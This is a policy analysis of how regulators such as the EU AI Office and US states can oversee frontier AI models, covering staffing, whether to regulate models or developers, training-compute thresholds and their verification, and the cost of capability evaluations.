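Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, which supervises models with systemic risk. She added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

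Journalists reported slightly lower figures when enforcement began in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, gave 37 officials. The difference from Virkkunen's figure could come from departures or from staff who are not officials. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies, which would make the unit about twice as large as the other reports suggest. But 38 is so close to the other counts that AP was more likely describing the existing unit.

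The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in 2025, found that recent vacancies paid between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Staff must be EU citizens, and officials feel pressure to balance nationalities. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026. According to tportal, the Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

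By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025. The institute has no AI law to enforce, so its technical staff can spend more time on models.

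Several people have proposed a larger EU team. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the AI Office's safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff combined. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit, but the 160 may include staff who supervise the less powerful models too.

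California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act assign reviewers less clearly than the EU does, and neither law sets a staff number. A headcount for either state would also be less informative than the EU's, because state officials mainly receive documents.

### Staff time per model

If the EU's safety unit has 40 people who spend 60% of their time reviewing models, and the rest on guidance, meetings, legal work and correspondence, it has 24 staff-years for review each year. The table divides that time equally among the covered models, and does the same for a unit of 160 people. It counts 52 weeks to a staff-year.

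| Covered models | Where the number comes from | Weeks per model, 40 staff | Weeks per model, 160 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Low count reported in April 2026 | 104 | 416 |
| 30 | Roughly Epoch AI's count for mid-2025 | 42 | 166 |
| 77 | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | 16 | 65 |
| 165 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 8 | 30 |
| 306 | High forecast for the end of 2028 | 4 | 16 |

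With 12 models, two people could work on each all year. With 30, each model would get 0.8 staff-years, and with 165, a little under eight weeks of one person's time. Assuming 36 staff instead of 40 would cut each figure by only a tenth, so uncertainty about the number of models matters much more than the disagreement over the unit's size.

Pour Demain's 160 people could give each of 165 models about 30 weeks of work, compared with the 42 weeks that 40 people can now give each of 30 models. To keep giving each model 42 weeks, the unit would need 220 people by the end of 2028, or between about 140 and 410 across the range of the forecast.

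The time a proper review takes is harder to estimate. Early on, the AI Security Institute reviewed models at a rate of about 15 a year. If it had employed its 90 technical staff throughout, that would be six staff-years per model. The true figure must be lower, because the team started smaller and also does other research. But even a quarter of that, 1.5 staff-years, would be nearly twice what the EU unit could spend on each of 30 models.

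#### What the average leaves out

An equal division overstates some workloads because forecasts of cumulative totals include models that developers no longer offer. Epoch AI's 33 include GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, and a reviewer has little reason to spend 42 weeks on either. The number of new models may be a better guide to the workload. The median forecasts rise from 77 to 165 in two years, or by about 44 a year. If the unit of 40 reviewed only new models, it could spend about 28 weeks on each.

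The totals also cover models anywhere in the world, including some that may never reach the EU market. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, so an official who has studied one company's testing methods can often use that knowledge on its next model. Delescluse said his unit was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models before enforcement began, tportal reports. The European Commission describes these talks as technical compliance dialogues about how providers assess and reduce risks.

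Variants, however, add review work without adding to Epoch AI's count. A company can train a model further after its release, or connect it to new tools, and give it abilities that the first review did not examine. Under EU law, the result may still be the same model. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the variants it leaves out could be significant in their own right.

The 60% share may also be optimistic. Transformer puts the AI Office's responsibilities at well over 100. Since August 2026 these have included requesting information from more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Christoph warned that changes to the AI Act would give the Office more work, such as supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Other units can take on some of these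 tasks but will sometimes need the safety unit's experts.

No agency would divide its time equally among the models. It could spend a few days on most of them and a year on the two or three that worry it most. To choose those, it needs a quick second test for the covered models, and the time each test takes matters more as the group grows. If the test takes one person two weeks, checking 165 models uses 6.3 of the 24 staff-years and leaves 17.7 for thorough reviews, enough for almost 12 at 1.5 staff-years each.

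### Adding reviewers instead of covering fewer models

Governments can bring in outside experts without hiring them. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts will support enforcement. If each panel member spent 20 days a year on evaluations, the panel would supply 1,200 days, or about 5.5 staff-years at 220 working days a year. That would add nearly a quarter to the 24 staff-years in the example.

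From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for annual outside audits. Each additional developer that crosses the threshold will then have to hire an auditor, and the state will only have to read the result. The state's workload will still grow, but much more slowly.

These audits can replace only part of a review, because auditors do not have to test the models. Suppose a third of the EU unit's 24 staff-years goes to checking whether companies did what they promised in their documents. That leaves about 28 weeks of technical work for each of 30 models. If the EU required audits like those in Illinois, and auditors did all the checking, the unit could spend the full 42 weeks on technical work. This would be a large gain for an overseer that evaluates models itself, but it would do little for California, whose officials do not have to evaluate them.

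The gain also depends on finding competent, independent auditors. Illinois has rules against conflicts of interest, but the company chooses its auditor and may prefer an undemanding one. A public register could help by making bad auditors easier to identify, though new auditors would still have to be trained. AB 1405, a bill that California legislators introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and letting the public report their misconduct.

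Christoph judges that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own specialists. If several governments require outside reviews at once, they will compete with each other and with AI companies for the same people, and fees will rise before the number of reviewers does.

Charging developers, as New York and Illinois do, can pay for a larger public team as the rules cover more developers. The EU would need more than money, because its pay scales, slow procedures and citizenship rule would still limit whom it can hire. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs a different administrative approach as well as more funding, with competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication for its experts.

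## Whether to cover models or the companies that make them

An agency that cannot hire enough reviewers can also reduce its caseload by changing what counts as a case. A law can attach duties to each version of a model, to a family of versions that share one original training run, or to the company that makes them. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, so counting developers instead of models would reduce the caseload on that list from 33 to 12.

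### The case for covering developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would be accountable for all its risky activities, including those that have little to do with any single model.

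They give several examples of such activities. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds a powerful model. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might use a model only internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's other systems and staff. Or it might own both a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model trained on non-public data about biological threats. An official who examined each model alone could reasonably pass both, even though the company could use them together.

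Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial institutions according to features of the institution, such as its size, but regulates medicines one product at a time. Once a medicine has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions rarely make it riskier, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. The comparison to banks suits models that a company runs on its own servers, where it has to keep watching for new attacks. Open-weight models are closer to medicines because the developer cannot recall or repair the copies people have downloaded, so examining the model before release matters more.

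Covering companies also makes the definition of a new model less important. If a law requires a report on each new model, a broad definition requires one for every small adjustment, and a narrow definition misses important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in anything they are training, storing or running. Between those reports, companies would disclose major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk of severe harm. Officials would still have to judge which decisions were major, so some of the argument over definitions would remain.

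Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier and expect those firms and their budgets to change more slowly than the models do. But how stable the number of regulated firms is depends on what triggers regulation. Epoch AI's list averages 2.75 models per developer, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If that ratio held, there would be 60 developers to oversee. A fixed compute threshold would therefore cover more companies over time, as well as more models. A $1 billion spending test would cover fewer companies, though their number would also grow as AI budgets rose. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that lawmakers would need to adjust the spending test less often.

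### Small firms, spin-offs and weak models

A small firm can train a large model. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the processors for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so a firm could reach California's compute threshold while spending far less than $1 billion a year. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of AI laws, quotes his warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He was criticising a bill that focused on large, expensive models, but his point applies at least as well to a law that focuses on large companies.

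Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this. They write that they have no very good answer to how the law should deal with highly dangerous capabilities if these spread to many developers behind the frontier. They suggest a separate company-based regime if the number of firms is manageable, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose distinctive risks.

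After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They cautioned against thresholds based on features of the developer, such as headcount, which "may inadvertently ignore key players" (quoted in Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025), and thought training compute might be the most attractive option. Arnold and Bernardo had supported that preference in comments on the draft (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025), arguing that the challenges of advanced models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. This objection is stronger against headcount than against spending on AI, which at least rises with how much AI work a company does.

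#### Revenue as a filter

California's $500 million minimum counts all of a company's revenue, whatever it sells. *More on SB 53*, a critical blog post written before the bill passed, cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above that level in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Nearly all of them will license a model instead of training one, so revenue is useful only as a second filter, after compute. Revenue is also a poor sign of danger, since a model isn't safer just because a startup trained it.

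Lawfare, a legal affairs site, defends the revenue limit by arguing that it puts responsibility on the companies "with the most powerful and potentially highest risk systems". That is probably right for established companies, since good models tend to sell, but the argument fails for a startup with plenty of investors and no customers yet. The table compares three invented firms that each trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

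| Firm | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | In SB 53's upper tier | Above the $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with wealthy investors | $20 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| Retail chain | $10 billion | $200 million | Yes | No |
| Small laboratory | $20 million | $200 million | No | No |

The EU would presume that all three models have systemic risk, and SB 53 would put all three firms at least in its lower tier. But if the small laboratory's model were the dangerous one, neither company-level test would bring it under the heavier duties. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, might do so. CSIS reports that it would cover developers whose computing spending over 12 months exceeds $5 million for a model and $100 million for all their models. The laboratory would qualify if it spent just over half its budget on computing.

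#### Ways around a company-level test

A large company could divide its AI work among subsidiaries so that none of them reached the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the manoeuvre would be obvious. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue. A spin-off that remains an affiliate therefore stays in the upper tier, but if researchers leave to found an independent firm, its revenue is counted from zero. *More on SB 53* adds that such thresholds can favour large buyers who pay a smaller, exempt firm to do the regulated work.

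Outsiders can also make a model more dangerous after its developer has finished with it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can raise a model's abilities by connecting it to tools or giving it more computing time per question. Several outside groups have built systems on language models that help find software vulnerabilities, and once somebody publishes how to build such a system, anyone can copy it. A review of the developer's conduct would not cover those systems. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend adding oversight of companies and of finished systems to oversight of models.

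A developer with a sound company-wide policy may still test one model badly because of a deadline, or because it thinks the model is too small to matter. An official who reviews only the policy can miss this. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 left room for the problem. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the draft called for each large developer to explain how, if at all, it excluded models from its safety protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. An official who read only the protocol would have had to trust the company's judgement about the excluded models.

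### How existing laws mix the two

SB 53 regulates both companies and models, although Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes it as an answer to critics of SB 1047 because it targets companies instead of models. The law covers a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The required framework, whistleblower channel and summaries of internal use apply to the whole company, while each transparency report covers one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate step, but warn that it keeps some drawbacks of a compute threshold.

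The Legislature's amendments moved SB 53 closer to model-based coverage. Under the July 2025 draft, a developer that had trained one model using more than 10^26 operations had to publish a report on every new foundation model it released, including smaller ones. The California Assembly committee's later analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. A company that releases one very large model and ten small ones therefore has to report only on the large one. The draft would have required 11 reports, though companies could have reused earlier answers if their reasoning had not materially changed.

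This change matters because leading companies often release a small version of a model alongside the large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and they think the company's mini models probably did not exceed 10^26 operations. The July draft would have covered such a model because of the company that made it.

The EU attaches its duties to models but counts a provider's later versions of a model as the same model. The European Commission says in its guidelines that developers distil models, merge their weights and reduce their numerical precision, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A provider can also write a single copyright policy for all its models, and may be able to develop some safety measures once and apply them to all of them.

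Counting versions together saves the AI Office from opening a new case for every upgrade, but it relies on the provider to notice when an upgrade has changed the risk. CSIS reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice similarly lets signatories go without an outside evaluator if a model is sufficiently similar to one already considered safe. That is a good use of scarce evaluators if the two models have similar dangerous abilities. General benchmark scores would not establish this, because further training on a small amount of specialised data can add a dangerous skill without changing the scores.

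Arnold and Bernardo suggest choosing the unit separately for each duty. They would let one model stand for similar ones where a rule would otherwise only produce repetitive paperwork, but they think a rule meant to prevent a particular danger may have to cover modified and distilled versions. By that reasoning, whistleblower protection and defences against theft should apply to the company, while a test for help with biological weapons has to be repeated whenever a version's relevant abilities may have changed.

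### Forty models or eight companies

Suppose eight developers each release five covered versions a year, based on two original training runs. The agency has 24 staff-years for reviews, as in the earlier EU example. Reviewing one version thoroughly takes 1.5 staff-years, and reviewing a company's procedures, security and internal use takes one.

| Unit of coverage | Cases a year | What 24 staff-years can pay for |
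|---|---|---|
| Version | 40 | Thorough reviews of 16 versions |
| Family | 16 | A thorough review of one version in each family |
| Developer | 8 | 8 company reviews and thorough spot checks of 10 versions |

Reviewing all 40 versions would take 60 staff-years. Covering companies instead reduces the number of cases from 40 to eight, but it does not make models quicker to test. Reviewing the eight companies takes as much time as reviewing six versions. If one of the 40 versions has a dangerous flaw and staff choose which to examine at random, they have a 25% chance of examining it under company coverage and a 40% chance if they spend all their time on versions.

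The company reviews are therefore worth doing only if they prevent flaws, uncover other dangers or help staff choose what to test. If they correctly narrowed the search to 20 versions that included the flawed one, ten spot checks among those 20 would have a 50% chance of finding it.

If the agency covers families, it gives every original training run one thorough review but leaves 24 other versions unexamined. A two-week check of each would take 48 weeks, a little under one staff-year, so the agency could check them all by giving up one thorough review. That seems worthwhile if the short check can detect new abilities.

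If the developers doubled their output to ten versions each, the agency would still have eight company reviews to do, but its ten spot checks would cover only one version in eight. Company coverage keeps the agency's schedule steady, but the share of models it examines falls as developers release more of them.

### Whether the duties entrench large companies

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue from a firm with $50 million, 1% from a firm with $500 million and 0.05% from a firm with $10 billion. Duties that apply to everyone can therefore protect the largest companies from competition. *More on SB 53*, though hostile to the bill, accepts that exempting smaller firms arguably keeps the law from shielding incumbents in this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same argument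 for a high spending threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the revenue minimum was still $100 million, presents the exemption as a way to avoid unreasonable burdens on small open-source developers.

According to Caputo (2025), focusing on large companies also places the burdens on those "that can best bear them" rather than on users. But the paper warns that this approach assumed progress would keep coming from ever larger pre-training runs, and that there is growing evidence this period is ending. If smaller companies can make dangerous advances more cheaply, regulators can no longer assume that the risk lies with the companies best able to pay.

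Exemptions can also discourage competition. *More on SB 53* cites France, where firms take on extra duties at 50 employees, as an example of a threshold that distorts growth. A challenger near $500 million in revenue could have a similar reason to stay small. Under SB 53 that reason is probably weak, because publishing a framework and some reports should cost little compared with the tens of millions of dollars needed for one large training run. Annual audits like those in Illinois, or the continuous evaluation the EU requires, would strengthen the reason to stay small.

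Large companies might gain more from influencing the rules. In 2026, Lawfare reported that the US executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI that all frontier developers would belong to. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, but the article argues that well-designed governance and supervision can prevent this. The danger is greatest when a few companies dominate the membership, because they could favour standards that they already meet but that newcomers would find expensive to meet.

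The dispute arises partly because the same threshold often determines both who receives scrutiny and who pays for it. Arnold and Bernardo propose lighter duties instead of complete exemptions, so a small company might have to report on its model without running the same evaluations as a large one. A government could go further and test the small company's model itself, using fees from larger developers. Fees would then depend on revenue, and a dangerous model from a ten-person firm could still get a thorough review.

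## Screening by training compute: what it costs and what it shows

Whether a law covers models or companies, it needs a first test that someone can apply to every case. The laws described earlier use training compute for this. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the best measure for the purpose, though they consider it a poor guide to how dangerous any one model is.

Training compute is an indirect and imprecise indicator of how dangerous a model is. As developers use more compute to train a language model, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular pattern called a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or rely on them too heavily. But on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and an ability can appear suddenly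 even as loss falls smoothly. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can respond. Compute has become a weaker indicator of danger as developers have learned to train capable models with less of it.

Training compute is a cheap measure that is available early. Developers have to book thousands of chips in advance, so they can estimate a model's compute before they train it. An overseer can then ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the weights, when there is no finished model to test. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer using the same methods cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model, whereas it can lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less useful. A company that rents out chips can also confirm roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's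 design or data.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should determine which models get scrutiny, but generally not which safeguards they need. A developer that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine the safeguards. They would allow a few precautions from the start, provided the developer can drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. They argue that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. That seems right, since a needless notification takes a developer a few days of work, while a needless ban on release could cost it the whole training budget.

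### Two ways to count

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the size of the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The computer then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. Repeated data counts every time. In one example from the European Commission (2025), a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times counts as trained on about 10 trillion.

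Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues did a more detailed calculation that includes the extra work of processing long texts and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more.

The other method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

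Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If they ran for 68 days at 40% utilisation, the total would again be about 3.8 × 10^25. (The 68 days and the 40% are illustrative.)

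The table varies the utilisation rate for this model and for an invented one that a developer trains on 5,000 H100s for 60 days.

| Utilisation | Llama 3.1 405B | Invented model | Is the invented model above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.90 × 10^25 | 5.13 × 10^24 | No |
| 35% | 3.33 × 10^25 | 8.97 × 10^24 | No |
| 40% | 3.81 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 45% | 4.28 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |
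| 60% | 5.71 × 10^25 | 1.54 × 10^25 | Yes |

For Llama 3.1, the rate makes no legal difference, because any rate in the usual range puts total training compute above the EU's threshold and below California's. The invented model crosses the EU's threshold at 39%, so a developer that plans for 35% and achieves 45% will exceed the threshold unexpectedly.

That mistake would be within the accuracy the EU asks for. The European Commission lets providers use any method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and 1.15 × 10^25 is less than 30% above 8.97 × 10^24. Providers must also document their assumptions. The margin does not raise the threshold, so the developer would still have to notify the Commission once it knew that the model would cross the threshold.

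Using both formulas could reveal the mistake before training. Suppose the invented model has 120 billion parameters and its developer plans to train it on 16 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives 1.15 × 10^25, well above the hardware estimate. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), here 1.02 × 10^25. An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 1.01 × 10^25. Among 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the parameter and hardware estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

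Other inputs can cause larger errors. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that enters the wrong peak speed roughly doubles or halves its total. Developers can also overcount compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If such a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is fifteen times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

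### What belongs in the total

A developer with perfect records still has to decide which computing to include in the total. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count computing that directly updates the model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model.

| Computing used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
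|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the model | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |
| Existing models combined into a mixture of experts | Counts for all of them | Counts only for the largest |

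Synthetic data, which is generated by another model, could decide a borderline case. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on training its model. It also has a 400-billion-parameter model generate 5 trillion tokens and trains on the best tenth. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, so all the tokens together take 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's rule counts all of that compute, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and means the developer has to notify. The rule that Erben and colleagues propose would leave it out, for a total of 7 × 10^24.

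Erben and colleagues liken reusable synthetic data to any other dataset, and point out that an auditor may be unable to tell which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. The Commission's rule follows the recital more closely but is harder to apply to data a developer has bought, because the buyer may not know how much text the seller threw away. The rule would also let the developer in the example get back under the threshold by publishing its data. Few developers are likely to do so, since competitors could then train on the data.

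The two rules in the table differ most on combined models. If a developer joins ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule gives 10^26 and the other rule gives 10^25. Erben and colleagues choose the lower figure because joining models does not necessarily add new abilities, though they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argued that later training usually added about 1% to the total, that recounting compute for every fine-tuned version would be impractical, and that scaling laws describe pre-training. Reinforcement learning, a form of later training, has since become more important. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that later training used about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute. Leaving out that much could put a model below a threshold that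 its total compute exceeds.

The compute used in reinforcement learning is also easy to undercount, because the model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than learning from the results. AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in training and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

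Even a complete count of training compute is a poor measure of how much a model improved after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can match the improvement from using 5 to 20 times more training compute. They would rely on capability tests to measure those gains.

### When a developer knows it will cross

The EU's two-week deadline for notification starts when a provider learns that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's estimate of training compute becomes more reliable as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how much computing power it will have, but the model's size and data are still uncertain. Two to six weeks before, small test runs improve the estimate. In the last two weeks, the developer settles the design and commits the chips.

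The study recommends notification at that last stage, when the estimate is good and the developer has not yet spent most of the money. Elsewhere it puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training, though it acknowledges having little public information about how companies plan. The European Commission does not name a stage, but asks providers to notify if they can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold.

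The developer in the earlier example, which planned for 35% utilisation, would have no reason to notify before training. Suppose it finds from its logs after 14 days that the chips are achieving 45%. It then knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it has until day 28 to notify. The model will cross on day 52, and training will end on day 60.

An early notice is useful mainly because it gives an agency time to assign reviewers and set up tests. There is little to review yet, so Erben and colleagues suggest further reports when training ends and when the model is final. They also warn that some developers may move to continuous training, which has no single run to date the notice from. In that case, they would require a developer to give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

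### Checking a declared figure

All these figures come from the developer. In November 2026, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter about this. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter says that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

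The easiest check is to compare the developer's numbers with each other. The AI Office can estimate training compute once from the parameters and tokens, and again from the chips, running time and utilisation, all of which it can request from the developer. It can also compare the result with the energy the training used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider had broken the rules, while honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This check will catch careless errors and clumsy lies, but not a consistent set of invented numbers. Inventing them is harder for an open-weight model, because anyone can count its parameters.

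Cloud companies can provide evidence independent of the developer. They already record customers' chip use for billing, and can calculate the most compute a customer could have used. A customer that rented only 900 H100s for 60 days could not have reached 10^25 FLOP, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. A customer with 5,000 chips might have reached it, and the records can't settle whether it did unless they also show utilisation. A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre, in which case there is no independent record. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments' help or voluntary cooperation. Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request the records themselves, as proof that they have complied.

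If a developer declares nothing, officials first have to find the training run. They could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must, or keep a register of large computing clusters. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A register with that threshold would miss the 5,000 chips in the example, so the EU would need a much lower threshold. Employees could also report undeclared runs, and EU law already protects whistleblowers. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology is not ready.

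Officials could also estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did for its list. This method is too imprecise for a borderline model, but if Meta had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, less than a quarter of the real figure, the model's scores would probably have raised suspicion.

Counting training compute costs developers little, because they already track chips that cost them millions of dollars. The extra expense comes from keeping records that an outsider can follow, and it is highest near the threshold, where small items such as synthetic data can change the result. Cloud companies would bear most of the cost of usage records and identity checks, and some may refuse to risk their customers' confidentiality. Comparing a developer's own figures would take the agency little time. If each model took three days, checking the 77 models in the median forecast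 for the end of 2026 would take 231 working days, or little more than one of the 24 staff-years in the earlier example. Investigating cloud records abroad would take far longer, so the agency would have to reserve that for a few suspicious cases.

It makes sense to save the effort of checking compute counts for undeclared runs and large understatements. The difference between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is almost no evidence of how dangerous a model is, and if the Commission is worried about a model just below the threshold, it can designate it without proving that the developer miscounted. California's officials have no such power, so under SB 53 a small error in the count can decide whether a developer is covered.

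## Screening by measured capability: what it costs and what it adds

An agency can check a compute count without running the model, but somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do, and tests differ greatly in cost. General benchmarks, automated exams in subjects such as science and programming, are usually cheap. Safety benchmarks are also mostly automated, but each tests for a specific danger, such as skill at hacking. Full dangerous-capability evaluations cost the most, because specialists spend weeks finding out how much harm a model could do with good tools and few safeguards.

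### What the tests cost

The cost of running a general benchmark depends heavily on the model tested. Running *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on Earth systems and natural hazards, cost $43 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and $3,272 for Claude Fable 5. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running a model once through a common set of programming tasks at several hundred dollars, and once through a longer set at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

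These benchmarks test agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine agent benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or roughly $490 per model per benchmark. Harder tests can cost far more. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Running nine models on it cost $125,606, about $14,000 each, and 62% of the money went to runs that failed. *EarlyEval* proposes reducing this waste by predicting how a run will end and stopping it early.

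A safety benchmark can be cheap to run. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how stealthily AI agents carry out hacking tasks, cost $345 to run on eight models, including the fees for three other models that graded the results.

Full evaluations have no comparable price list. The best guide to how long they take is the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The evaluators should have qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers to fix bugs that lower its scores. The 20 days are elapsed time, so staff time depends on team size. If a separate team of three worked full-time on each of the code's four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber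 offence and harmful manipulation), the evaluations would take 240 staff-days, a little over one staff-year.

Some evaluations also need human experts for comparison. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, gives the example of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills by the evaluation organisation METR. One pass by a model costs $140 to $840 in computing, but METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts. Those would take 71 working days if each lasted the full eight hours allowed.

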